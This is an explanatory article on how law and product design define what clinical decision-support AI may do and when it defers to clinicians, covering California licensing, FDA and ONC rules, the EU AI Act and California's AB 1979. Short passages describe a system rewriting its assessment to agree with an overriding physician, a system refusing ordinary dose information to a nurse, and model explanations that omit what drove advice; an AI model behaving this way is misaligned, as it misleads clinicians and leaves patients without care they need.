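# Scope of practice and deference to clinicians in clinical AI decision support

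## What scope of practice, decision support and deference mean

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives patient-specific information or recommendations to inform a decision about care, such as an alert that warns of a drug interaction as a doctor types an order. Newer systems run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can propose a diagnosis or write a treatment plan. Most of the decisions this software informs belong by law to licensed professionals. A professional's scope of practice is the set of clinical acts they may lawfully perform, and writers on clinical AI now also use the term for the acts a system is permitted to perform. Beyond those acts, developers and lawmakers usually expect the system to defer, meaning that it leaves the decision to a clinician. People use "defer" for several different arrangements, each of which can fail a patient in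 its own way.

Many US physicians already use AI in their work. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 of them in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% of the 1,342 who answered the question on use named at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Another 9% were unsure what their practice offered. The headline figure of 81% combines these two groups as "any awareness or use", but the AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, presents it as the share who use AI. The self-reported 72% is the better figure for use. Much of that use is reading and paperwork. About 39% have AI summarize research and standards of care, which need not involve a particular patient, while 17% use it to assist diagnosis.

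### How the law divides clinical work

Each US state has a medical practice act, a statute that reserves certain acts to people with a license. The rules described here are California's. *Opinion No. 80-1205* (Deukmejian and Weiskopf, 1981), a formal opinion from the state Attorney General's office, quoted the act as it then stood, which made it a misdemeanor to diagnose, treat, operate or prescribe for a physical or mental condition without a certificate or other legal authorization. The opinion also defined prescribing as selecting a particular drug and dose for a patient and issuing an order for its supply. This definition is useful for AI because software can select the drug and dose without having any power to issue the order.

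Licensing boards administer these statutes by issuing licenses, publishing guidance on who may do what, and disciplining people who practice outside their scope. Besides holding a license, a clinician must be competent at the task. The California Board of Registered Nursing's *An Explanation of the Scope of RN Practice Including Standardized Procedures* (1995, last revised in 2011) treats a nurse who undertakes a procedure without that competence as grossly negligent.

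A hospital also grants each physician privileges, a list of the kinds of work the physician may do there, so a surgeon with a full state license may still have no right to operate in a given hospital. California regulations give a hospital committee a similar role for registered nurses. The committee approves the procedures that let nurses perform medical functions and recommends how the hospital should authorize individual nurses to use them (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 22 § 70706.2*).

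A patient has been on 10 mg of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for two years and has a week of tablets left. A physician may renew the prescription, raise the dose, switch the drug or stop it.

A nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with advanced training, can often do the same under one of two legal arrangements. Under the older one, the nurse practitioner orders drugs following a written procedure worked out with a supervising physician, according to the California Board of Registered Nursing's copy of section 2836.1 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The physician may decide how much supervision is necessary, according to Counsel Stack's text of the section. A 2020 law, AB 890, allows nurse practitioners who meet extra requirements to prescribe without the written procedure or a physician's supervision, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 2837.103.5*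 shows. They still need a plan for referring complex cases and emergencies, as the California Hospital Association's *AB 890 Allows Nurse Practitioners Greater Independence* (2020) explains.

A registered nurse without that further training ordinarily gives the drug on a physician's order and watches how the patient responds. If the nurse decides whether to renew the prescription, the California Board of Registered Nursing requires a "standardized procedure", a document that nurses, physicians and administrators write together. It must specify which functions nurses may perform and in what circumstances, what training and how much supervision they need, how the institution will check their competence, and when they must contact the physician immediately. Whether such a document can cover prescribing is less clear than the board's guidance suggests. Deukmejian and Weiskopf concluded in 1981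 that it could not, contradicting a paper the board had issued the year before. The board's later guidance still lists prescribing among the functions that need a standardized procedure, so a clinic whose nurses renew lisinopril this way is relying on the board's reading.

Medical assistants, who are unlicensed, have the narrowest role. The Medical Board of California bars them from diagnosing, treating or doing anything that requires assessment, generally requires a supervisor on the premises, and holds the physician responsible for using them properly. An assistant may phone the lisinopril refill in to a pharmacy. The board's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2018 copy) allows this under direct supervision if the refill is routine, the dose is unchanged, and the patient's chart contains a standing order for it. It does not allow assistants to phone in new or altered prescriptions. *Medical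 Assistants* (Webb, 2017), a set of slides by the board's staff counsel, gives the same conditions more briefly.

The pharmacy receives much the same request in all these cases, but they differ in who judged that this drug, at this dose, is still right for this patient. A medical assistant may measure and record a blood pressure of 162/98 but may not decide what it means. The Medical Board of California applies this rule so strictly that assistants may not chart how a patient's pupils respond, because it counts that as interpretation. The same distinction separates software that measures from software that interprets, although an update alone can move a program from one kind to the other.

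### Four roles for a system

*Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as an advisor within human reasoning, a monitor over it, or an autonomous actor that replaces it. For questions of scope, it helps to divide the roles by what a person must still do before the patient gets a drug.

| Role | What the system does with the lisinopril renewal | What a clinician does before the order goes out |
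|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows recent blood pressures, kidney function, potassium and the last refill date | Interprets the results, decides, writes the order |
| Recommends | Advises renewing at 10 mg, or raising the dose to 20 mg, and gives reasons | Accepts or rejects the advice, writes the order |
| Drafts for approval | Fills in the complete prescription | Reads it, then signs, edits or rejects it |
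| Acts alone | Sends the prescription to the pharmacy | Nothing, though someone may audit it later |

Drafting an order differs from recommending one, even when the drug and dose are identical, because a clinician who has to write the order must at least think about its contents, while one who is shown a finished order can sign it without doing so. Safety then depends on independent review, in which the clinician examines the basis of the recommendation closely enough to be able to reach a different conclusion. The main threat to this review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Such omissions can happen even with a system that only informs. If the screen leaves out a potassium result, a busy physician may never look for it. Researchers have looked for automation bias by giving clinicians wrong AI advice.

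An autonomous system is one whose output takes effect on a patient's care without a clinician's prior approval. Utah has begun to test this role for prescribing. An autonomous system that decides whether lisinopril is still appropriate is doing what a nurse practitioner does. Its renewal repeats an existing prescription without changes, as the assistant's phone call does, but the assistant works from a standing order, so a licensed person has already made the judgment about that patient.

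Evidence about a system in one role does not carry over easily to another. Safavi-Naini and colleagues treat "assigned authority" as a separate dimension from the medical condition, the setting and the task, and argue that validating a system for one combination of these gives minimal evidence about how it performs in another. This is a conceptual claim, and probably too strong, because a system that misreads potassium results when it advises will also misread them when it acts. But if physicians in a trial saw every recommendation and rejected the bad ones, the patients' results reflect the physicians as well as the software and don't show how the software would perform alone. California's nursing rules similarly authorize nurses function by function, with conditions on training and setting.

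### Four things called deference

A system that only advises defers to clinicians by design, because it never issues an order, however simple the case. Every prescription renewal therefore waits for a person, and a patient with a week of tablets left can run out while an uncomplicated request sits in an inbox. A physician who faces sixty such requests at the end of a day will also be tempted to sign them unread, which would make the physician's final say a formality.

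Abstaining from a kind of task restricts the subjects a system will handle. A developer might let a system summarize charts but have it decline every question about doses, much as California bars medical assistants from performing telephone triage on their own. This makes sense for work the system hasn't been tested on, but it goes too far when it withholds ordinary reference information from someone who can use it. A night nurse who asks for the maximum daily dose of lisinopril and is told only to consult a physician still has to care for the patient and may end up guessing.

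Handing over a particular case is more selective. The system renews lisinopril in general but sends a request to a clinician if, say, the patient's last potassium result was high, because the drug can raise potassium to dangerous levels. A nurse practitioner's referral plan and the clause in a standardized procedure on when to contact the physician are close equivalents in human practice. The threshold is hard to set because handing over too few cases lets dangerous ones through, while handing over nearly all of them saves no work and makes urgent requests hard to find among dozens of trivial ones. No threshold helps if the system fails to identify a case as difficult.

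An override is a clinician's decision not to follow a system's output. Suppose the system warns of a potassium level of 5.9, well above the normal range, and the physician renews the lisinopril anyway. The system may be right to yield, because the physician may know that the laboratory reported a damaged sample and that a repeat test came back normal, neither of which is in the record yet. But the physician may also have dismissed the warning without reading it. A system that yields in both cases, or that rewrites its own assessment to agree with the clinician, is over-deferring, which means yielding when the evidence calls for a warning, a question or a refusal. A nurse, by contrast, can have a duty to object to a prescription without having the authority to change it. The California Board of Registered Nursing says that a nurse's independent functions include judging whether a patient's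 signs are abnormal and then reporting them, referring the patient or starting emergency procedures.

### Authority and expertise

The law determines a clinician's authority to decide, but whether the clinician knows better than the system about a particular patient and drug is a factual question whose answer can vary from case to case. The law links authority to knowledge through training. An opinion by Deukmejian and Weiskopf repeated an earlier argument that nurses should not furnish drugs because they had studied too little pharmacology: it was one of seven subjects that shared fifteen semester units, whereas pharmacists trained for four years. By that measure pharmacists had a good claim to prescribe, but until 1977 the state's pharmacy law, quoted in the same opinion, allowed only physicians, dentists, podiatrists and veterinarians to do so.

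Clinicians' legal authority and their knowledge also change at different times. The California Board of Registered Nursing says that when the legislature widened the nurse's role in the 1970s, many nurses were already doing the expanded work and demonstration projects had shown that they could do it safely. AB 890 likewise changed what some nurse practitioners could do without a physician, without changing their medical knowledge.

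"Defer to the clinician" therefore combines two instructions: leave the decision with the person who has the authority to make it, and treat that person's opinion as correct. The second does not follow from the first. In the lisinopril case, the physician can keep the power to renew while the system keeps the potassium warning on the screen and asks for a reason. Similarly, a system that outperformed physicians on average would not thereby gain the right to prescribe, partly because someone has to answer for the result. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, 31% put clear liability frameworks first, and that option also had the best average rank.

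Giving a clinician the final say identifies a person who is answerable, and it may also catch the system's mistakes. These are separate reasons. A statute can secure answerability, but catching mistakes depends on whether clinicians can tell when the system is wrong and have time to check, which only evidence can establish.

### Where the norm is written

Rules about deference appear in the law on software, in the law on practitioners and in the design of the product. Software law covers whether a program counts as a medical device and what its maker must show before selling it. Practitioner law covers who may prescribe, under whose supervision, and what the standard of care requires of the person using the program. The standard of care is the conduct that the law expects of a reasonably competent professional in the same circumstances. States have recently been adding rules written for AI.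 *Licensure and Regulatory Implications in the Face of the AI Revolution*, a short law-school post by Martin, cites a count by the consultancy Avalere Health that at least 29 states and the District of Columbia had passed a bill on AI in health care by August 2025. The bills mostly concern insurance claims, disclosure and operations, or scope of practice.

Design is the least visible of these places, but it probably has the most influence on routine clinic work. The developer chooses which results appear beside the lisinopril draft, how high potassium must be before the system hands the case over, and whether a physician must give a reason for dismissing a warning. A statute may require a licensed person to review every prescription, while the product has a button that approves forty at once. A developer may also be stricter than the law and block dose advice that a physician could lawfully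 receive.

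## United States and European rules on decision support software

In the United States, software intended to help diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, and its maker may then need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Congress narrowed this rule in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016. The act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a CDS program is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

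1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyze or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
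4. The maker intends it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and does not intend the professional to rely primarily on any of them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets each criterion. It is guidance, so it does not bind the agency or software makers, who may satisfy the statute in another way.

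Criteria 1 and 2 sort programs by the data they use. Software that turns a laboratory instrument's electrical response into a potassium level processes a signal, so it is a device. A program that reads "potassium 4.0" from the patient's record uses medical information. The frequency of measurement also matters. One blood glucose result is medical information, while the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. Blood pressures from separate clinic visits generally do not form a pattern. A program that advises on lisinopril from office readings can therefore meet both criteria, but one that analyzes readings from a continuous blood pressure sensor cannot.

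A "health care professional" in criterion 3 is anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. FDA lists physicians, registered nurses, pharmacists and respiratory therapists. A program can therefore advise a registered nurse to change a prescription that the nurse has no authority to change, and still fall outside device regulation. Software that advises patients or caregivers always fails the criterion, and software that advises an unlicensed medical assistant probably does too.

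### What independent review requires

The exemption makes sense only if a clinician reviews the software's advice before it affects the patient and can tell good advice from bad. Criterion 4 of the statute covers this, and it depends on what the maker intends. A maker meets it by giving clinicians the means to check the advice, and probably keeps the exemption even if a hurried physician accepts many recommendations without opening the explanations.

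The FDA recommends that the maker tell clinicians what the program is for, which patients it suits and what data it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, including the data it used and the results of clinical studies. With each recommendation, the program should show the relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing or unexpected data.

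Two of FDA's examples show how demanding this can be. One program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker names the intended users and patients and publishes summary results, and the decision isn't urgent. FDA still classes it as a device because clinicians cannot tell exactly what information it considers, whether the maker kept the development and validation data separate, or which variables most influenced the advice. The other program ranks depression treatments by their results in published studies. FDA also classes it as a device, because the maker withholds the full study reports and the program does not identify the studies that best match the patient.

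As written, these standards are high, but a maker that believes its program meets all four criteria can sell it without asking FDA first. FDA says some developers may need usability testing to check whether their design meets criterion 4. It does not generally ask them to show that clinicians catch wrong advice, though researchers have tested this in trials. Congress let the health secretary return a type of software to device regulation, after notice and comment, if the secretary finds it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

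### How the FDA's reading changed

The FDA published its final guidance on clinical decision support software in September 2022, after drafts in 2017 and 2019, and replaced it on January 6, 2026. A corrected version on January 29 removed leftover references to time-critical decisions. The 2022 wording is still available in *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics. Fulmer and Paulsen (2022) gave the same reading in FDA slides titled *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*.

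Under FDA's 2022 guidance, a program that gave a single specific recommendation failed criterion 3. FDA reasoned that such a program directs clinicians instead of supporting them, whereas a list of options, even a ranked one, leaves them a choice. The 2026 guidance keeps this interpretation but adds a policy of enforcement discretion for programs that give one recommendation when "only one option is clinically appropriate" and that meet the other criteria. The device requirements still apply to these programs, but FDA does not intend to enforce them.

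It is hard to say how often that condition holds. One of FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another is a program that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, taking the patient's preferences into account. In both situations, physicians often have several reasonable choices. Either the agency means to apply the condition loosely, or these examples cover fewer products than they seem to.

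FDA's position on risk scores changed the most. Under the 2022 guidance, any risk probability or score for a specific disease counted as a specific output, so a program that calculated one was a device. In 2026 FDA extended its enforcement discretion to a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and to one that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. FDA will still regulate the cardiovascular program if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

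Under the 2022 guidance, a program for time-critical decisions failed both criterion 3 and criterion 4. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of FDA slides on the new text, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency has dropped urgency from criterion 3 but still considers it under criterion 4, because a clinician with no time cannot review anything. A program has to meet all four criteria, so urgent software is a device under either version. The new enforcement discretion covers only programs that fail criterion 3 alone, so it does not extend to urgent predictions, which still fail criterion 4.

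FDA also shortened its argument about automation bias. A passage in the Innolitics transcript says that the bias may be more likely when software offers one selected answer instead of a list. The 2026 guidance omits this passage but keeps the definition of automation bias and the point that urgency makes it worse. The new text contains no evidence that clinicians have become better at questioning single answers. A defender of the change could reply that when only one treatment is right, adding inferior options to make a list would make the advice worse. That is a good argument if the software is correct that only one treatment is right.

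FDA changed its disclosure recommendations less. In 2022 it wanted a summary of the program's logic or methods. It now accepts a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods, in as much detail as suits the user. It also asks makers to put the facts that matter most for the decision first, to avoid information overload. That should help a physician with sixty requests to get through, although it lets the maker choose which facts matter most.

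Lawyers disagree about how much the updates change. The headline of Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, describe them as more than minor and find it unusual that FDA sought no public comment. For makers of risk scores, the changes are surely more than minor, since a whole class of products can now reach clinics without FDA review. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions without a basis in the statute. They had a point about single recommendations, because criterion 3 does not require software to offer a list. The condition on urgency has a firmer basis in criterion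 4, since a maker can hardly intend clinicians to carry out a review they have no time for.

### Three products under the criteria

The table shows how FDA's reading applies to three programs. The first warns that taking lisinopril with a potassium supplement can raise potassium too much. The second tells a physician to raise the lisinopril dose to 20 mg. The third warns that a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

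| | Interaction alert | "Raise lisinopril to 20 mg" | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (criteria 1 and 2) | Meets both: drug list and official labeling | Meets both: office blood pressures and laboratory results | Depends: single results pass, hourly monitoring data fail |
| Recommendation to a professional (criterion 3) | Meets it | Fails: a specific treatment | Fails: a specific diagnosis |
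| Independent review (criterion 4) | Meets it if the source is on view | Meets it if the basis is on view | Fails: too urgent |
| Under the 2022 guidance | Not a device | Device | Device |
| Under the 2026 guidance | Not a device | Device, but FDA will not enforce if no other option is appropriate | Device |

A drug interaction alert is easy to check because the physician can follow a link to the drug's labeling and read the warning there. FDA says that software that issues these alerts should provide the link.

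The software's regulatory status can depend on how it presents the dose recommendation. For a patient with a blood pressure of 162/98, a physician might raise the lisinopril dose, add a second drug, or first ask whether the patient has been taking the tablets. Since several options are appropriate, the enforcement discretion should not apply. But the maker could have the program list all three options with the higher dose first, and a prioritized list meets criterion 3. The product would then no longer be a device, although a physician who habitually takes the first suggestion would get the same advice from it.

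FDA's assessment of the sepsis alarm has to make up for the review that the clinician has no time to do. The classification brings the maker under device regulation without banning the alarm, and FDA can require evidence of how the alarm performs. This division of work is sensible because a wrong or missing alarm leaves the least time for correction when an event is imminent.

### A language model's stated reasons

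None of the examples in the 2026 guidance is a language model, although FDA mentions "AI/ML techniques" among the approaches that a maker might describe. Suppose a model reads the lisinopril patient's chart and recommends 20 mg, citing a last blood pressure of 162/98, normal potassium and kidney function, and a named guideline that advises a higher dose. A physician can check each of these against the chart and the guideline within a minute or two. To that extent, the model provides the explanation FDA recommends of how the patient's data match the criteria in a guideline.

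The physician cannot tell from the explanation what produced the recommendation. A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, so they can all be true without describing how it arrived at the advice. The practical danger is that the explanation will omit something important. If a note in the chart records that the patient stopped taking the tablets ten days ago, the high pressure is little evidence of whether 10 mg is enough, but a physician who checks only the three stated reasons will find nothing wrong with them. FDA faulted the mammogram program partly because clinicians could not learn which variables mattered most, and an inaccurate list of variables from a language model would not fix that problem.

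A reasonable reply is that criterion 4 concerns the basis for the recommendation, and if that basis is a published guideline, the clinician can judge the advice without knowing how the model found the passage. A product built this way would retrieve and quote the guideline, show the patient's results beside it and state what was missing from the chart. It could probably satisfy criterion 4 if its maker also published good validation results for that task.

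Free-text reasons from an open-ended assistant are a much weaker case. The maker, not the model, has to supply the validation results and describe the data, and a maker that trained its model on a vast body of general text can hardly show that the data represent a particular clinic's patients. Clinicians may also ask such an assistant to interpret a heart tracing or advise on someone who is collapsing. If the maker intends either use, the product fails criterion 1 or criterion 4, respectively, however good its explanations are.

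### Disclosure rules for health-record software

Federal rules on electronic health records impose a separate duty to explain predictive tools, but that duty ends on December 28, 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software, and hospitals and clinicians need certified software to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments. ONC's HTI-1 rule took effect on March 11, 2024, and required compliance from December 31 of that year, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

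HTI-1 covered "predictive decision support interventions", tools that derive relationships from training data and use them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. In *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024), Arnold & Porter expected this to include large language models when a certified developer supplied them for decision support. According to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*, the duty applied to tools that the developer supplied as part of its certified product, whoever had built them. It did not apply to a tool that a hospital built for itself.

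For each covered tool, users had to have access to plain-language facts called source attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists them, including the intended use, out-of-scope uses, training and test data, measures of validity and fairness, and the schedule for continued checking. The entry on out-of-scope uses came close to a written scope of practice for the software. A physician could have learned from it, for instance, that a tool for hospital patients was not intended for outpatient clinics.

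ONC published its HTI-5 final rule on October 28, 2026. The rule removes every source attribute requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision support rules as they were, TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports. ONC did scale back its other cuts, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed.

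ONC defends the rule as a whole by arguing that well-established functions will stay on the market without a certification requirement. According to Legal 500, the agency cites survey data in which 99% of hospitals reported having a certified record system in 2024. The argument applies poorly to the disclosures, because developers had to provide them for just under two years. Hospitals can still demand the same information by contract, and National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers to check their duties under contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law. A large hospital system can probably negotiate for the information, but a small clinic that buys the standard product may not be able to.

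The timing matters for risk scores because FDA began exercising enforcement discretion for many of them in January 2026, and ONC's disclosure duty was the other federal rule likely to show physicians the training data and accuracy of the scores they use. FDA's discretion still depends on criterion 4, but the agency does not have to review a product's explanation before it goes on sale.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

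European law regulates decision support software even when a clinician can review its advice. Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. The EU Medical Device Regulation requires that assessment for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Much AI decision support is therefore high-risk, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

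The provider may build the oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the hospital to put in place. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 14(4) lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Clause (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and being able to monitor it for faults. For example, the provider of the lisinopril product would have to disclose that it had never tested the system on dialysis patients, which it could do in a manual. If potassium results stopped arriving from the laboratory last Tuesday, the screen should make that obvious, because a manual can't.

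Clause (b) concerns awareness of automation bias, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision. FDA uses automation bias to decide which software to regulate, while the EU makes awareness of it a design aim. A provider might try to meet this modest aim with a banner that physicians stop noticing within a week, or by having them enter their own decision before the advice appears. The Act does not specify which approach to use, though only the second changes how the physician works.

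Under clause (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using any available interpretation tools. A physician can't interpret a score of 0.3 without knowing whether it means a 30% chance of kidney injury this week or a rank among the clinic's patients.

Clause (d) protects the physician's power not to use the system in a particular case and to disregard, override or reverse its output. If approving a draft takes one click and changing it takes nine, few physicians will use this power at the end of a long day. Reversal takes more engineering, because someone needs a quick way to cancel a prescription after it has gone to the pharmacy. The clause does not require the system to withdraw its warning when the physician overrides it.

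Clause (e) calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. For software that only advises, switching it off may be enough. If the software sends renewals by itself, a safe halt also has to pass waiting requests to a person.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet bind medical devices. The Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the start date for AI in products that already need an outside assessment. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Medical devices fall under the later date. As adopted, the Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market at the start date unless their design later changed significantly, so a provider that launches before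 that date may avoid Article 14 for years.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a change that would stop Article 14 and the AI Act's other high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. It would revise the device regulations and move them to a different part of the Act's annex of product laws. The Commission would then have to bring in the requirements through later rules under device law. The change would take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted it.

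The American and European approaches give makers different incentives. In the United States, a maker that explains its advice well can avoid device regulation, so it has a commercial reason to keep a clinician involved and to present its output as a list. If its software fails the criteria, it can still seek authorization from FDA, which has authorized some devices to act without a clinician. A European provider gains no exemption by offering three options instead of one. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, so even interaction alerts are regulated there. Article 14 would also apply to such software if it used AI, but probably not if it only followed rules that people had written.

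The European text also gives regulators a stronger basis for requesting evidence. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, so an assessor could reasonably ask a provider to show that physicians using the product notice its mistakes. The US Criterion 4 requires only that the maker intend to make review possible.

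## California's law on clinicians' independent judgment

California's AB 1979 regulates the hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use decision support, while the federal and European rules fall mainly on the companies that make it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. One part extends the state's medical confidentiality law to companies that offer health chatbots to consumers. The part on clinical judgment creates section 22758.5 of the Business and Professions Code, which GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reprints in full.

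### The duty, the bans and the exemptions

Whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care, a clinic must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider, acting within their scope of practice, "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". This wording protects the ability whether or not the provider uses it, so a clinic that takes such steps probably complies even if its physicians accept every recommendation without thinking. A law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), says the clinic must ensure that the provider "exercises" this judgment, which is a stronger duty than the statute imposes.

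The statute treats a tool as decision support only if it is AI and its output aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. A drug-interaction alert that follows fixed rules may not qualify, because California defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. FDA's classification of a product doesn't affect the duty, so a California clinic that uses a risk score still has it even if FDA has chosen not to enforce its device rules against the score.

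Under the first ban, a clinic may not let AI "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people. A clinic would violate it by using a system that decides on lisinopril renewals and sends them to the pharmacy unaided, so California clinics could not copy the prescribing pilots for which Utah has waived some of its rules. The section has no exemption for devices that FDA has authorized to act without a clinician. If the law reserves the diagnosis such a device makes for licensed people, using the device that way appears to be illegal in California unless federal law overrides the ban.

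The second ban prohibits a clinic from using AI to direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in performing a licensed function. A medical assistant may phone in a routine lisinopril refill under a standing order, and software may presumably remind the assistant to do it. But the clinic may not use software to guide the assistant in judging whether a blood pressure of 162/98 calls for a higher dose. Trainees working toward a license may use such tools in a supervised course.

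The law exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as reminders and notices that a record has changed. Its definition of decision support also leaves out appointment booking, payment processing and patient education, as long as the task needs no license. These exemptions clearly cover a text message about a refill, but it is less clear whether they cover software that writes up a visit, because a clinical note usually contains the physician's assessment as well as a record of what the patient said.

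### Enforcement

The section's requirements apply to organizations, but its enforcement clauses reach a large hospital only indirectly. The state's two medical boards have jurisdiction over violations by physicians. If a violation amounts to practicing a health profession without a license, the relevant licensing board can also seek an injunction. An injunction fits the two bans better than the duty, because a hospital that gives its licensed physicians too little time to think is not obviously practicing without a license. The section sets no fines but preserves any remedies under other laws.

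The June draft was much tougher on hospitals and clinics. They could have faced a misdemeanor charge, with a fine of up to $1,000 or up to 180 days in jail, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to a committee analysis in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). Legislators removed the reference to unfair competition on July 2 and later removed the remaining penalties for hospitals and clinics. Prosecutors might still use the Unfair Competition Law, because it covers unlawful business acts generally, but they would have to argue that it applies, which the June draft had made explicit.

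Most of the state's health licensing boards told legislators that complaints would rise, but they could not estimate by how much because they had no data on how often AI violations occur.

### How the wording changed

The ban on AI directing unlicensed staff was in every version from March onward. The rule about professional judgment changed repeatedly.

| Amended text of 2026 | What the clinic had to do about professional judgment |
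|---|---|
| March 16 | Not use AI for any activity that requires it |
| April 9 | Not use AI to replace it |
| April 23 | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on a system's output, and that a professional exercises independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on it |
| June 17 | Ensure the same about "solely", and that the professional retains the ability to exercise judgment in that review |
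| July 2 | Take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional retains the ability; not let AI independently perform licensed functions |

The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored the bill. In its fact sheet, *A.B. 1979* (2026), the union accuses health care employers of using AI to replace nurses or erode their judgment, and cites AI agents marketed as $9-an-hour substitutes for registered nurses. It argues that because an AI system holds no license and no board can discipline it, letting it do licensed work amounts to unlicensed practice by a machine. It also cites a study in which clinicians who used AI to draft messages to patients spent 22% more time checking for mistakes. If checking uses up the time saved on drafting, a clinic that wants the savings has a reason to check less carefully.

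In its argument to the Assembly Health Committee, the union criticized the usual "human in the loop" arrangement, in which the software makes the substantive decision and a clinician signs off. It wanted a "human in command", meaning a clinician who makes that decision. Assembly Member Mia Bonta, the bill's author, cited an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate.

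Physicians, hospitals and technology companies objected that the early drafts would ban useful tools. The California Medical Association said the bill would keep AI out of patient assessment, education and documentation even under a physician's direct supervision. That was a reasonable reading of the March text, because nearly everything a physician does requires professional judgment. The April 9 text was narrower, but a coalition of opponents called the word "replace" too vague to interpret, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026). The committee responded by adding the "solely" clause, and the Assembly passed that version 48 to 15 on May 21.

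TechNet, a technology trade group, agreed that AI should not override clinicians but wanted the bill to distinguish risky uses from harmless ones such as reminders. The California Hospital Association still claimed in its June 24 letter, *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), that the bill would prohibit the use of AI in health care. This was an exaggeration, since by then the text expressly allowed decisions based on AI output if a professional reviewed them. The association's better argument was that licensing boards and the standard of care already govern professional judgment.

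Scripps Health, a hospital system, objected that a hospital cannot "ensure" that no clinician ever relies solely on AI, because it cannot observe how each one reaches a decision. The July 2 amendments largely met this objection. Farouk (2026) wrote in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* on July 30 that the hospital association had become neutral because of the amendments. The state medical association had already disappeared from the published lists of opponents. TechNet, Scripps and the records company Epic were still on the Senate's list in mid-August.

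### What the "solely" clause would have done

Under the April 23 text, a clinic broke the law whenever a physician approved a draft with no information beyond the draft itself. Now it breaks the law only if it failed to take reasonable steps to protect the physician's ability to judge, or if the AI performed the function independently. California therefore still forbids a refill system that acts alone, but it no longer holds the clinic responsible every time a physician signs without thinking.

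The change also narrowed the work the rule covers. Under the April 23 text, clinical decisions included educating patients and handing them over to another clinician. The enacted law does not mention handovers or a general category of clinical decision, and its definition of decision support excludes some patient education.

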